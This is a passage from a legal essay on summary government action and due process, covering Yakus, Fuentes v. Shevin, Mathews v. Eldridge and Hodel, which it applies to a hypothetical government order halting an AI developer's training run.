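On the criminal trial, Stone reasoned that people can lose a constitutional right by failing to assert it in time. Railways and shippers had long faced prosecution for departing from official freight rates, although they could challenge the rates only before a separate commission. He left open whether a defendant could object to a regulation that was unconstitutional on its face, and whether the government could convict someone who was still diligently pursuing a protest.

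In *Willingham*, decided the same day, Justice William O. Douglas wrote that judicial review after a rent order took effect was all that due process required "under the war emergency". He reasoned that Congress could have fixed rents itself without hearing any landlord, and did not have to hold an agency to a stricter rule. Hearing thousands of landlords beforehand might also have defeated the programme.

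### The dissents in Yakus

Justice Owen Roberts thought the Act gave the Administrator unlimited discretion. He argued that almost any price policy would serve at least one of the Act's seven stated purposes. He called judicial review under the Act "a solemn farce" because no court could show that the Administrator's judgment was wrong. The procedure made this worse, because an objector had to submit his evidence before he knew what data the Administrator had used, and the Administrator could then add any material he liked to the record without facing cross-examination.

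Roberts supported this with figures. In the 31 reported decisions he found, the Emergency Court had dismissed 28 complaints and sent three back to the Administrator, and two of those three did not involve the merits. The regulations may mostly have been sound, so the figures do not prove that the review was a sham. But Stone's argument depended on the later hearing being adequate, and he had little evidence that objectors could win at that hearing.

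Justice Wiley Rutledge, joined by Justice Frank Murphy, accepted far more of the scheme. He agreed that Congress could create a single court for challenges and keep regulations in force until that court ruled. The lid on prices, he wrote, "had to go on, go on tight and stay tight". He objected to how the scheme handled criminal trials. Congress may deny a court jurisdiction, but he did not think it could tell a court to convict people while forbidding it to consider whether the rule they broke was constitutional.

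He imagined a regulation that set a lower maximum price for merchants of one race or religion. On the broadest reading of the majority's argument, a court would have to convict such a merchant for charging more if he had missed the 60-day deadline. The first question Stone left open could allow a court to avoid that result, but Stone did not say how he would answer it.

In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), which concerned a similar bar in the Clean Air Act, Justice Lewis Powell suggested that *Yakus* might rest on Congress's war powers and might not support such a bar in peacetime.

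### How far the war cases reach in peacetime

Roberts complained that the majority never made clear whether its decision depended on the war. The opinions support either reading. Stone referred repeatedly to wartime inflation and the "special circumstances" of the case, and Douglas limited his conclusion to the war emergency. But both justices relied on *Phillips*, a peacetime tax case, and both said that the Act's standards were as definite as those in peacetime statutes that the Court had upheld.

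Douglas himself soon used the war cases in peacetime. His opinion in *Ewing*, the vitamin case, cited *Yakus* and *Willingham* alongside *Phillips*. The general principle that a later hearing can suffice is therefore not limited to wartime, but the harsher features of the 1942 Act, especially the bar on challenging a regulation at a criminal trial, have much weaker support in peacetime.

Wartime powers can also outlast the fighting, so a court that defers to a war measure may still be deferring to it years later. The price control Act did not expire until 30 June 1947, nearly two years after Japan surrendered. The U.S. Supreme Court described the enemy property statute in *Stoehr* as strictly a war measure. Yet Congress expressly excluded that statute from a resolution of March 1921 that treated the war as over for the purposes of other emergency laws, according to a note to the U.S. Congress's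 *Trading with the Enemy Act* (1917).

Whether Congress has acted matters more than whether there is a war. In *Yakus*, Congress had named the danger, chosen price caps as the remedy, set standards for the Administrator and provided for judicial review. Stone's general sentence is about what "the legislature" may authorise, so it does not support an official who acts on his own view of what is urgent. President Truman tried to take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War, which Congress had never declared. He had no statute authorising the seizure, and he lost in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). EBSCO's *Wartime seizure power and the Supreme Court* contrasts his defeat with the government's success in *Stoehr*.

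A president who ordered a training halt simply by declaring an emergency would be in much the same position as Truman. An agency that designated a developer a national-security threat without clear statutory authority could face the same problem. The government would be in a far better position, even without a war, if a statute defined the danger and provided for judicial review. *Yakus* would still be an imperfect precedent, because the beef regulation bound every wholesaler, while a training halt would single out one company.

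The 1942 timetable would also be a problem for an AI developer. A dealer who protested on the day a regulation came out might wait 90 days for the Administrator's first response, which could be only a notice of a hearing, and any court challenge came after that. Beef dealers who eventually won could resume selling at a higher price, but a developer could wait longer for its first answer than the training run would have taken.

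## The three conditions stated in Fuentes v. Shevin

By 1950 the Supreme Court had upheld summary action in cases involving bad poultry, disputed taxes, a troubled savings association and enemy shares, but it had not said what those cases had in common. It explained this in *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), a dispute over a stove and a stereo in which the government had almost no interest of its own.

### A stove, a stereo and a clerk's stamp

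Margarita Fuentes of Florida bought the two items from the Firestone Tire and Rubber Company on instalments, for about $500 plus a financing charge of over $100. According to the official text of the case in *United States Reports Volume 407* (1973), she made her payments for more than a year. She owed only about $200 when she and Firestone disagreed over the servicing of the stove.

Firestone sued in a small-claims court to get the goods back. At the same time it applied for a writ of replevin, an order for a sheriff to seize goods that the applicant claims. The company filled in standard forms, and a clerk signed and stamped them. Later that day, before Fuentes had received a summons, a deputy sheriff and a Firestone agent came to her home and took the stove and stereo.

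Florida required the applicant to claim a right to the goods and post a bond for twice their value. The sheriff was supposed to keep the goods for three days, during which the buyer could recover them by posting a bond of the same size. Fuentes said that nobody told her about this option and that the deputy handed everything to Firestone at once. She also asserted that no defendant had used the option in 442 such cases in Dade County's small-claims courts in 1969.

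Pennsylvania's law, which the Court reviewed in the same opinion, asked even less of the applicant. He had to swear to the value of the goods, but he did not have to claim a right to them, and he never had to sue. One of the Pennsylvania plaintiffs, Rosa Washington, was in a custody dispute with her former husband, a deputy sheriff who knew the forms. He obtained a writ for their son's clothes, furniture and toys. (The dissent noted that the trial court had later found some of the allegations in her complaint to be incorrect.)

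The Court struck down both laws by four votes to three. Justices Lewis Powell and William Rehnquist joined the Court after oral argument and did not vote. They also took no part when the Court refused to rehear the case, according to the order in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972).

Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, thought a bond was a poor substitute for a hearing because it tests only how strongly the applicant believes in his own claim. He also wrote that the Fourteenth Amendment covers short deprivations and draws no bright lines around those of three, 10 or 50 days, although the length may affect what kind of hearing is due. A developer with a protected interest in its training run could cite that passage if the government argued that a 10-day halt was too brief to need a hearing.

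Under the ruling, a state could still seize goods before a final judgment if the creditor had first shown at a hearing that its claim was probably valid. Stewart left the form of that hearing to legislatures.

Justice Byron White, in dissent, pointed out that Fuentes had conceded she was in default. He thought mistaken claims were rare, since sellers would rather collect the price than repossess used goods, and he worried that the goods would deteriorate while a buyer waited for a hearing. He also predicted that creditors would get around the decision by rewriting their contracts, and that credit might become more expensive. Stewart answered the point about default by saying that people do not have to prove they would win a hearing to get one. Neither opinion gave figures on how often creditors made mistakes.

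### What each condition excludes

Stewart still had to explain why officials could seize food or collect taxes first when Firestone could not take back a stove. He said that the U.S. Supreme Court had allowed "outright seizure" without a prior hearing in only a few situations, and that these shared three features:

1. The seizure was "directly necessary to secure an important governmental or general public interest".
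2. There was "a special need for very prompt action".
3. The person who started the seizure was a government official, responsible for deciding under "a narrowly drawn statute" that it was necessary and justified in the particular instance.

The public-interest condition excludes seizures for private gain, which is how Stewart characterised Firestone's. It also excludes seizures whose main benefit is avoiding the time and expense of a hearing. Stewart wrote in a footnote that these ordinary burdens, which come with every hearing, cannot outweigh the right to one. The poultry case easily satisfies this condition.

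*Coffin Brothers*, the case about shareholders in a failed Georgia bank, fits less well than Stewart suggested. He described the lien on their property as protection against a bank failure, but the bank had closed about two months before the state demanded money from them. The money would have helped repay depositors, which is also an important interest, but it could not have prevented the failure.

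Stewart accepted that some private lawsuits could justify seizing property before a hearing. In *Ownbey v. Morgan* (1921), private creditors had attached a defendant's property to bring him before a Delaware court. Stewart accepted that case because a state has a basic public interest in its courts' jurisdiction.

The condition of prompt action excludes a statute that allows someone to seize property before a hearing in every case because a few cases are urgent. Stewart granted that a creditor might sometimes show that a debtor was about to hide or destroy the goods. But the Florida and Pennsylvania laws did not require this, and the plaintiffs' cases involved nothing of the kind. *Fahey*, the savings association case, meets the condition best, because of the risk of a run. The frozen poultry case meets it poorly, because Peckham had let the city treat unfit food in general as urgent, whereas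 Stewart's wording suggests that a legislature must define the urgent class with some care.

The condition about officials has several parts, and Florida met none of them. A private company decided to seek the writ, the clerk did not review its claim, and nobody considered whether the seizure had to happen at once. Florida had not kept what Stewart called "strict control over its monopoly of legitimate force". The official did not have to be a judge, and could even belong to the agency that wanted the property, but had to make a finding about the particular case. A statute that told an official to halt any training run above a certain size, without asking whether that run was dangerous, would have difficulty meeting this requirement, unless a court treated the statute as a general rule that needed no individual hearing.

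*Stoehr*, on enemy property, fits this condition reasonably well. *Fahey* fits it less well, because the statute the Supreme Court upheld there can hardly be called narrowly drawn.

### How well the earlier cases fit

The fit is uneven once the facts of each case are set beside the conditions:

| Case | Important public interest | Need for very prompt action | Official's finding under a narrow statute |
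|---|---|---|---|
| Food: *North American* (1908) | Strong: public health | Doubtful: the poultry was in cold storage | Strong: inspectors looked for listed defects |
| Drugs: *Ewing* (1950) | Moderate: misleading sales claims | Weak: nobody claimed the product was harmful | Fair: officials found probable cause, but one had not read the whole booklet |
| Tax: *Phillips* (1931) | Strong: public revenue | Weak: the taxpayer had 60 days to seek relief | Fair: officials determined what a particular taxpayer owed |
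| Banks: *Fahey* (1947) | Strong: depositors and credit | Strong: notice could start a run | Doubtful: the agency had wide discretion |
| War: *Stoehr* (1921) | Strong: the war effort | Fair: an owner might transfer the shares | Strong: the executive had to find enemy ownership |

*Ewing* is the hardest case to reconcile with the three conditions. Stewart cited it as protecting the public from "misbranded drugs", but the product was a vitamin supplement sold with a booklet that exaggerated its benefits, and the phrase makes it sound more dangerous than it was. The seizures also do not seem directly necessary, since the government could already bring one suit over the booklet. Justice Douglas's opinion in *Ewing* required only a hearing at some stage. By that standard Florida's law should have survived, because Fuentes was going to get a trial.

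*Phillips* raises the same difficulty. Stewart quoted Justice Brandeis's sentence about governmental needs that must be met immediately, adding emphasis to it, but left out his sentence about "mere postponement". This makes *Phillips* look like a case about urgency, when Brandeis had relied at least as much on the fact that the taxpayer would get an adequate ruling later.

So Stewart's account partly revises the earlier cases. I find it more defensible as a rule for future seizures than as a description of past ones, but a government lawyer could fairly argue that *Ewing* and *Phillips*, which the Court did not overrule, allow more summary action than his conditions do.

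The list also leaves out *Yakus* and *Willingham*, the wartime price and rent cases. Stewart was describing the seizure of property, and a price cap leaves the goods with their owner. An order to stop using one's own computers falls between the two. Stewart wrote in a footnote that deprivations other than seizure normally require a prior hearing as well, so the government could not avoid that requirement just by leaving the computers where they were.

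### The yacht that could sail away

In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court applied the conditions and upheld a seizure. Pearson had leased a pleasure yacht to two residents of Puerto Rico in March 1971. In early May 1972 the authorities found marijuana on board and charged one of the lessees. On 11 July the police seized the yacht without notice, under statutes that allowed the forfeiture of vessels used to carry drugs.

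The police notified the lessees within 10 days, as the law required. The lessees had 15 days to challenge the seizure. Nobody did, so the government kept the yacht, which it had valued at $19,800, for official use. Pearson knew nothing about the marijuana and first heard of the seizure when it tried to repossess the yacht over unpaid rent. A three-judge federal court, relying mainly on *Fuentes*, held that seizing the yacht without prior notice and a hearing was unconstitutional.

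The Supreme Court reversed. Justice William Brennan, who had joined Stewart's opinion in *Fuentes*, took the conditions in order:

- Seizure gave Puerto Rico's courts jurisdiction over the yacht so that they could rule on forfeiture. It also helped to stop further illegal use and to enforce the criminal law.
- Someone who received advance warning could move the yacht elsewhere, hide it or destroy it.
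- Government officials, not self-interested private parties, decided whether the statutes justified the seizure.

Seven justices, including Stewart, joined this part of the opinion.

Brennan's point about prompt action was really about surprise. The authorities had waited about two months after finding the marijuana, long enough to hold a hearing, but the yacht could leave as soon as its users knew that the police wanted it. The condition is therefore easier to meet where notice would let someone defeat the order, and harder where the property cannot be moved. The U.S. Supreme Court later required a hearing before the seizure of a house in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993).

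Brennan spent much less time on the official's finding. He did not ask how narrow the statutes were or what the police had to establish before acting. In this part of the opinion, he also did not discuss Puerto Rico's financial interest in seizing property that it could keep or sell.

### Mitchell and Di-Chem

Two days before the yacht decision, the Court had upheld a private creditor's seizure that plainly did not meet the conditions. Lawrence Mitchell had bought a refrigerator, a range, a stereo and a washing machine from the W. T. Grant Company in Louisiana. The store said he was behind on his payments and obtained a writ to seize the goods without telling him first.

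Louisiana's procedure was more careful than Florida's. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mitchell v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1974) explains that, in the parish where the case arose, the writ required a sworn statement of specific facts, a judge's approval and a bond. The buyer could demand a hearing immediately after the seizure, and the store then had to prove its grounds or return the goods.

White, who had dissented in *Fuentes*, wrote for the majority. Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, records the vote as five to four. He stressed that the seller also had an interest in the goods. The buyer's title was "heavily encumbered", he wrote, because the store held a lien for the unpaid price, and the store could lose that lien if the buyer passed the goods on. Documents can also usually settle whether a buyer has missed a payment.

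The majority consisted of the three *Fuentes* dissenters and the two justices who had not voted in that case, while all four members of the *Fuentes* majority dissented. Stewart thought the Court had in effect overruled *Fuentes* and that nothing but the Court's membership had changed. Powell, who joined the majority, agreed that it had overruled *Fuentes* in part. White maintained that the procedures in the two cases were different. His argument has some merit, since a judge who reads sworn facts can catch mistakes that a clerk who only stamps the papers cannot.

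The Court showed that the difference mattered in *North Georgia Finishing, Inc. v. Di-Chem, Inc.* (1975). Di-Chem claimed that North Georgia Finishing owed it about $51,000 and had the company's bank account frozen under Georgia law. A court clerk issued the writ on an affidavit that contained little more than the creditor's conclusions. No judge took part, and the law did not provide for a prompt later hearing. The Court struck down the procedure by six votes to three. White again wrote the main opinion, and he relied on *Fuentes*. Stewart, who had earlier said that *Fuentes* was overruled, acknowledged that he had spoken too soon.

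Justice Harry Blackmun complained in dissent that the Court should not have decided *Fuentes* by four votes to three. Two seats had been vacant when the case was argued, but the new justices had joined before the decision and could have heard it again. But White's opinion gave *Fuentes* the support of a full Court, at least as applied to procedures with so few safeguards. White also refused to give a company's bank account less protection than a consumer's appliances. He reasoned that freezing the account could do irreparable harm, so the law had to guard against an initial mistake.

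### A test, a description or a set of factors

Stewart described the conditions as what had been true "in each case", but then tested the Florida and Pennsylvania laws against each one. He also applied them to search warrants, which need no prior hearing because the state has a strong interest in catching criminals, evidence can disappear, and nobody can get a warrant without showing probable cause.

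After *Mitchell*, the three conditions cannot be a test that every seizure must pass. The store was protecting its own money and asked for the writ itself. The Court upheld the procedure because of other safeguards, chiefly the judge's involvement and the immediate later hearing. *Calero-Toledo* suggests that the conditions are close to sufficient when the government acts for itself, though even there Brennan called the situation "extraordinary".

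Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have usually weighed the competing interests directly, and the three conditions remain useful as factors in that weighing. The public interest and the need for prompt action affect how much weight the government's side deserves, and the official's finding affects how likely a mistake is. A government that is weak on one condition may be able to make up for it with other safeguards. If the statute behind a training halt were broad, for example, officials could present sworn evidence to a judge before the halt and offer the developer a hearing the next day. Louisiana used a similar procedure when a man fell behind on payments for a washing machine.

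## The balancing test of Mathews v. Eldridge

In 1972 officials stopped George Eldridge's Social Security disability benefits without an oral hearing. His lawsuit produced the test that courts have mostly used since to decide whether the government must hold a hearing before it deprives someone of liberty or property.

### How Eldridge lost his benefits

According to Justice Lewis Powell's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a state agency sent Eldridge a questionnaire in March 1972, nearly four years after his disability benefits began. He answered that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to tell him it had tentatively found that his disability had ended in May. It gave its reasons and said he could ask for time to send more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back,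 and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency made its finding final, the Social Security Administration agreed, and his payments stopped after July.

Eldridge could have asked the state agency to reconsider. If that failed, he had a right to an evidentiary hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who decides disputes inside an agency. A recipient who won received all the benefits that officials had withheld. But the hearing stage alone took 10 to 11 months, so a recipient could wait more than a year for a decision.

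He went to court instead and argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to the oral hearing first. Two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two, according to *SSR 76-23c* (1976), the Social Security Administration's reprint of the opinion. Justice William Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, dissented with Justice Thurgood Marshall.

Eldridge had received notice, reasons and a chance to answer in writing before his benefits stopped. The result in *Mathews* therefore does not directly support an order issued without warning, and a government defending one has to rely on the Court's balancing test.

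### The three factors

Powell wrote that deciding what due process requires generally means considering:

1. "the private interest that will be affected by the official action";
2. "the risk of an erroneous deprivation of such interest through the procedures used", together with "the probable value, if any, of additional or substitute procedural safeguards";
3. "the Government's interest, including the function involved and the fiscal and administrative burdens" of the extra or substitute procedure.

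*Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood!*, by Lawson, Ferguson and Montero, traces the three factors to the brief of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court. The brief drew each factor from earlier decisions, and together they matched the three reasons the government thought it should win. But the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions that supported Eldridge, told the Court that it agreed with the list and disputed only how the factors applied.

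The third item in the brief covered only the administrative burdens and costs of more procedure. Powell widened it to the government's interest in general, which matters for summary action because it lets courts consider the harm that the public may suffer while officials wait for a hearing.

### How the Court applied them

On the private interest, Powell reasoned that a recipient who eventually won would get full back pay, so he stood to lose only the use of the money in the meantime. *Goldberg* had protected people in the same position, but they were destitute by definition, whereas disability benefits do not depend on financial need. A disabled worker might have savings, a pension or a working spouse, and could turn to other public assistance if he became poor enough.

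This is the least convincing part of the opinion. Powell admitted that the hardship could be significant, and that someone too disabled to work could hardly take a temporary job while he waited. In a footnote, he cited government statistics for 1965 showing that the median family of a disabled worker had an income of $2,836 and liquid assets of $940. A year without benefits would have exhausted such savings.

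Powell's argument about the risk of error was stronger. Welfare cases often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth, while disability cases depended mostly on written reports from doctors who had examined the recipient. Doctors can explain their findings in writing, and describing X-rays and test results aloud does not make them clearer. The recipient's representative could also see the whole file before the benefits stopped. Some cases would still depend on credibility, but Powell said the rules should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Justice Peckham had reasoned similarly about poultry when he considered unfit food as a class.

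Eldridge's supporters replied that officials reversed these decisions too often for the written procedure to be reliable. The parties offered very different reversal rates, depending on which decisions they counted:

| Reversal rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 58.6% | Reversals among reconsideration decisions that recipients appealed |
| 12.2% | Reversals at any stage, as a share of all denials of benefits |
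| 3.3% | The same, leaving out reversals at the reconsideration stage |

Powell thought the highest reversal rate misleading because it covered only people who had lost on reconsideration and appealed again, and he preferred to look at all denials. About three-quarters of the reversals came at reconsideration, where the median wait was two months, so excluding them left only the people who waited much longer. He also doubted that a reversal showed an earlier mistake, because recipients could add evidence at any stage and officials had arranged new medical examinations in roughly 30% to 40% of appealed cases in fiscal 1973. He called the figures relevant but "certainly not controlling".

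He was right about the 58.6%, but the 3.3% understates the error rate. It omits people who wrongly lost benefits and did not appeal, and it counts two months without income as no deprivation. The new examinations only partly help the government, since some of them might have prevented a mistake if officials had arranged them earlier. That possibility supports requiring better medical evidence more than it supports requiring an oral hearing.

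In weighing the government's interest, Powell expected most recipients to demand a prior hearing if their benefits continued until it was over. The government would have to pay for the hearings and would rarely recover the benefits paid to people who turned out to be ineligible. The parties' estimates of the cost varied widely, and Powell said only that it "would not be insubstantial". Cost alone could not decide the question, but he thought it had to count, partly because money spent on ineligible people might come out of the benefits of eligible ones.

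Nobody claimed there was an emergency in Mathews. The government won because the Court thought an oral hearing would prevent few mistakes and that its cost outweighed the benefit.

### The test as arithmetic

A federal appeals court soon applied the same reasoning where the owner got no hearing of any kind beforehand. Milwaukee's traffic officers could tow an illegally parked car and charge the owner $50 for removal and storage. A trial judge required a hearing before towing except in an emergency, such as when the car was blocking traffic. *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee* (Posner 1982) reversed that requirement.

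Judge Richard Posner described *Mathews* as a cost-benefit test. He estimated a safeguard's benefit by multiplying the value of the property interest by the chance that a government error would destroy that value without the safeguard, and compared it with the safeguard's cost. This version assumes that a hearing would catch every error. He corrected for that in a later case about parking tickets, *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997), by counting only the errors that the extra procedure would prevent.

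He put the test in words, but it is easy to write in symbols. A prior hearing is due when

**(p₀ − p₁) × L > C**

where:

- p₀ is the chance of an erroneous deprivation if officials act without a prior hearing;
- p₁ is the chance of one if they hold the hearing first;
- L is the loss that an erroneous deprivation causes and a later hearing cannot repair;
- C is the average cost, per case, of holding the hearing first, including any harm that occurs during the delay.

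In Milwaukee, the private loss and the risk of error were both small. The owner usually lost the use of the car for a few hours, and an officer is very unlikely to be wrong about whether a car is in a no-parking zone. The burden of a prior hearing was larger than it looks, because the city could not notify an absent driver and hold a hearing while the car was still there. Requiring one would therefore have ended the towing of illegally parked cars and removed a deterrent to bad parking.

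Some invented figures show how the comparison works. Suppose that officers tow 2 cars in 100 by mistake, and that a prior hearing would reduce this to 1 in 200. Suppose also that an afternoon without a car costs its owner $40, on top of charges that the city refunds if he wins, and that towing a car at once is worth an average of $20 to the public. Then:

- the benefit of a prior hearing is (0.02 − 0.005) × $40 = $0.60 per tow;
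- its cost is at least $20 per tow, before counting anybody's time at the hearing.

So no prior hearing is due. With the other figures unchanged, one would be due only if the owner's loss exceeded about $1,333, perhaps because he lived in the vehicle or ran a business from it.

The test gives a different result for abandoned cars. Their owners are unlikely to drive them away, so the city can give notice without losing the chance to tow. Milwaukee dropped its appeal against a prior-notice requirement for those cars because it decided that complying would not be difficult.

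### What balancing changed

The *Fuentes* conditions required officials to have a special reason to act promptly if they seized property before a hearing. Under *Mathews* balancing, urgency is one thing that can make C large, and the government can win without it if the stakes are low and the trigger is reliable. Milwaukee defended its towing of cars on this basis, although the tows were admittedly not emergencies.

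The other *Fuentes* conditions also become matters of degree. A strong public interest adds to C, and a careful official finding lowers p₀. Balancing can in principle work against the government even in an emergency, if the loss is large enough and officials are often wrong, although a short written exchange might then be enough. In a training halt, the developer would lose far more than a car owner who loses an afternoon's use of a towed car, and it is much harder to tell whether a model is dangerous than whether a car is on a yellow line.

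Posner, writing for an appeals court, read *Mathews* as superseding *Fuentes* wherever the two conflicted, because *Mathews* was the more recent decision. He also pointed out that, as in the yacht case, public officials were acting for regulatory reasons and a warning would have let the owner remove the property. The comparison is imperfect, because a driver who moves his car after a warning has stopped the violation, and the city loses only the deterrent.

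Posner also had the practical objection that making an emergency a constitutional requirement would force traffic officers to make constitutional judgments in the street. The trial judge had tried to sort Milwaukee's parking rules into emergency and non-emergency ones, and had counted blocking a private driveway as an emergency but not parking in a loading zone. Another appeals court followed Posner in *Cokinos v. District of Columbia*, and *De Franks v. Mayor and City Council of Ocean City* later treated his analysis as an example of how the *Mathews* factors apply to towing.

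### Objections to the test

Critics often complain that nobody can measure the quantities in the test. The Court in *Mathews* had no agreed figure for the error rate or the cost. Posner conceded in *Sutton* that "quantification will rarely be possible", and he called his own calculations in *Van Harken* "inexact, to say the least". Drivers in Chicago wanted the police officer who wrote a parking ticket to appear at the hearing. Posner assumed that this would cut mistaken findings from 5% to 2.5%. With an average fine of $55, that would save a driver $1.38 on average, while each appearance would take an officer away from other work for about two hours.

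But the figures could be badly wrong without changing the answer, because the cost in the towing example above is more than 30 times the benefit. The arithmetic is much less useful when the cost and benefit are close, or when the parties dispute the estimate of harm itself.

Lawson and colleagues agree that the three factors fail as a way of making or predicting decisions, because no common unit exists for adding them up. But they argue that the Court never intended a formula. In their view, due process had always depended on what was fair in the circumstances, and lawyers needed a shared way to argue about fairness. They fault later courts, including the Supreme Court itself, for treating the factors as a formula. This is a good defence of the opinion, but it gives little help to an official who must decide quickly whether she may act before a hearing.

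Another objection, made by Mashaw in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, is that the Court concentrated on technique and neglected the values that the Due Process Clause reflects. The usual example is dignity. A person may reasonably want to be heard before officials take something from her even if she is going to lose, but the test gives no value to a hearing that prevents no mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with Justice Stewart's statement in *Fuentes* that people do not have to prove they would win a hearing to get one.

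Defenders can point out that *Mathews* still requires some form of hearing before a deprivation becomes final. Powell quoted Justice Frankfurter's view that the right to be heard before suffering a grievous loss is "basic to our society". The balancing test determines when the hearing takes place and how elaborate it is. A court could also count dignity as part of the private interest, though Powell did not. The objection is stronger for a disabled worker than for a corporation, whose complaint will usually be about money and time.

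For summary action, the most important objection to the test is that it lets the government estimate its own need. Powell gave "substantial weight" to the good-faith judgment of benefits officials that their procedures were fair. In *Sutton*, Posner deferred to traffic officials on whether towing worked better than higher fines, because they knew more about it than judges did. An agency that wants to act first has an obvious incentive to conclude that waiting would be dangerous, and it may hold most of the evidence.

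Powell deferred to officials only on the fairness of a settled procedure, and he thought this especially justified because recipients could state their case before they lost anything. He said nothing about accepting an official's word that a particular danger was urgent. The government can also lose under the test, as it did in *James Daniel Good*, which applied *Mathews* balancing and required a hearing before the seizure of a house.

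*Adaptable Due Process*, a law review article, argues that courts may also have to weigh the factors again when a programme changes. It cites changes in welfare programmes since *Goldberg*, including automated eligibility decisions that recipients find hard to challenge.

### A challenge from history

Some justices would now confine the test to government benefits. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), owners of seized cars asked the U.S. Supreme Court to apply *Mathews* and require an early hearing, before the one that would decide whether the government could keep the cars for good. The Court declined to apply the test because it had already settled the question in two forfeiture decisions after *Mathews*. It ruled against the owners six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Culley v. Marshall* page.

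Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, went further and would not use *Mathews* when the government takes private property, according to *High Court Forfeiture Case Has Seed for Due Process Test's Demise* (2024), a Bloomberg Law commentary by the appellate lawyer Keith Bradley. In those cases, he would give no special weight to the government's interests and would look to history to decide when less than a full hearing is enough.

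This approach could make a training halt harder to defend, because a developer's computers are private property. The government could no longer rely only on the harm that delay would cause, and would have to find a historical practice that resembled stopping a computation. Only two justices took this position. But the majority also looked to history, and the Federalist Society's *An Observation About Culley v. Marshall* suggests that the majority may have done so partly to keep those two justices' votes.

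## Stopping a mine at once: Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining

In 1972 a dam made of coal waste collapsed near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, leaving 124 people dead and 4,000 homeless, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. Five years later Congress passed the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act, which lets a federal inspector stop a mine immediately with a cessation order. The Court upheld that power in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981). Earlier cases mostly concerned goods, money or prices, but *Hodel* concerned an order to stop running a business on one's own land, which makes it the closest precedent for halting an industrial activity.

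### What the inspector must find

Under the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining*, the Secretary of the Interior can act on any information, including a tip from a neighbour. He normally gives the state regulator ten days to deal with the problem, but he must skip that wait if the informant adequately proves that significant environmental harm is imminent and that the state has failed to act. Then he sends an inspector. A tip alone cannot justify a cessation order, because the finding behind the order must come from a federal inspection.

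The inspector must order mining to stop if a condition, practice or violation does either of these things:

- it creates "an imminent danger to the health or safety of the public";
- it is damaging land, air or water, or is reasonably likely to, in a way that amounts to "significant, imminent environmental harm".

The operator need not have broken any rule, since a dangerous condition is enough.

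The U.S. Supreme Court quotes Congress's definition of imminent danger to the public, which covers anything reasonably likely to do "substantial physical harm" to people outside the mine's permit area before it can be fixed. Under that definition, there is a reasonable expectation of death or serious injury if a rational person "would not expose himself or herself to the danger" during the time needed to fix it.

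So the inspector has to compare how soon people could be hurt with how long the repair would take. This is more precise than asking whether the situation is an emergency, but due process calls for a slightly different comparison, between how soon people could be hurt and how long a hearing would take. A repair may take three weeks and a short hearing three hours, so a hazard can be imminent under the Act even when there is time to hear the operator first.

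The Secretary's regulations defined environmental harm much more loosely. Any adverse impact on land, air or water counts, including harm to plants and animals. The harm is significant if it is "appreciable and not immediately reparable". It is imminent if it is already happening or may reasonably be expected before the deadline an inspector would set for a repair.

If a violation poses neither kind of threat, the inspector issues a notice instead. The operator gets up to 90 days to fix the problem and an opportunity for a public hearing, and the inspector orders a halt only if the operator fails to fix it. Congress thus separated urgent violations from the rest, which the Florida and Pennsylvania laws in *Fuentes* had not done.

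### From the order to the courts

Under the U.S. Code, the operator can challenge a cessation order in several ways and can pursue some of them at the same time.

1. **The order.** The inspector gives the operator a signed, written order that describes the problem, the remedy and the part of the mine affected. He may stop the whole mine or only the relevant part. If stopping will not remove the danger, the Secretary must also order the operator to take further steps.
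2. **Temporary relief.** The operator can immediately ask the Secretary to lift the order for the time being, and the Secretary must answer within five days. He may agree only after a hearing near the mine, and only if the operator is substantially likely to win and lifting the order would not endanger the public or cause significant, imminent environmental harm.
3. **The informal hearing.** The order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at the mine or close enough for people to view it.
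4. **Formal review.** The operator has 30 days to apply for a trial-type hearing. The Secretary must normally issue a written decision within 30 days of the application, and the order stays in force in the meantime.
5. **The courts.** The operator can ask a federal district court to review a refusal of temporary relief or the final decision. The judge works from the agency's record and must accept findings that substantial evidence supports. He can suspend the order on much the same conditions as the Secretary.

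The 30-day expiry is a useful safeguard because the order lapses if officials do nothing. The rule on temporary relief helps the operator less than it first appears to, because an operator who says his dam is safe has to come close to proving it within five days, and the Secretary can refuse relief without a hearing.

### The evidence of mistaken orders

In October 1978 an association of Virginia coal producers, 63 of its member companies and four landowners sued to block the Act. The state of Virginia later joined them. Most of the case concerned a requirement to restore steep hillsides after mining and whether Congress had the power to impose it. A smaller part concerned the cessation orders.

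In *Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association, Inc. v. Andrus* (1979), Judge Glen Williams of the federal district court in western Virginia temporarily barred the government from enforcing most of the Act. He noted that federal inspectors had issued 35 cessation orders. The government compared these orders to collecting taxes and seizing a yacht. Williams replied that the government can refund a tax with interest and a yacht's owner can rent another, but that if a mine closes for even five days, its machinery rusts, its loan payments fall due, water collects and hillsides slide. This is a good answer to the tax cases, but not to the poultry case, where the loss was also permanent.

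After a 13-day trial, Williams (1980), in *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*, ruled that the procedure violated due process. He relied on three examples:

- Inspectors issued three cessation orders to the Paramount Mining Corporation for environmental harm. Paramount got hearings within 12 days, and an administrative law judge substantially vacated all three orders. By then heavy rain had put 30 feet of water in the pits. The company lost 5,000 tons of coal worth $160,000, and had spent $15,000 on engineers and lawyers.
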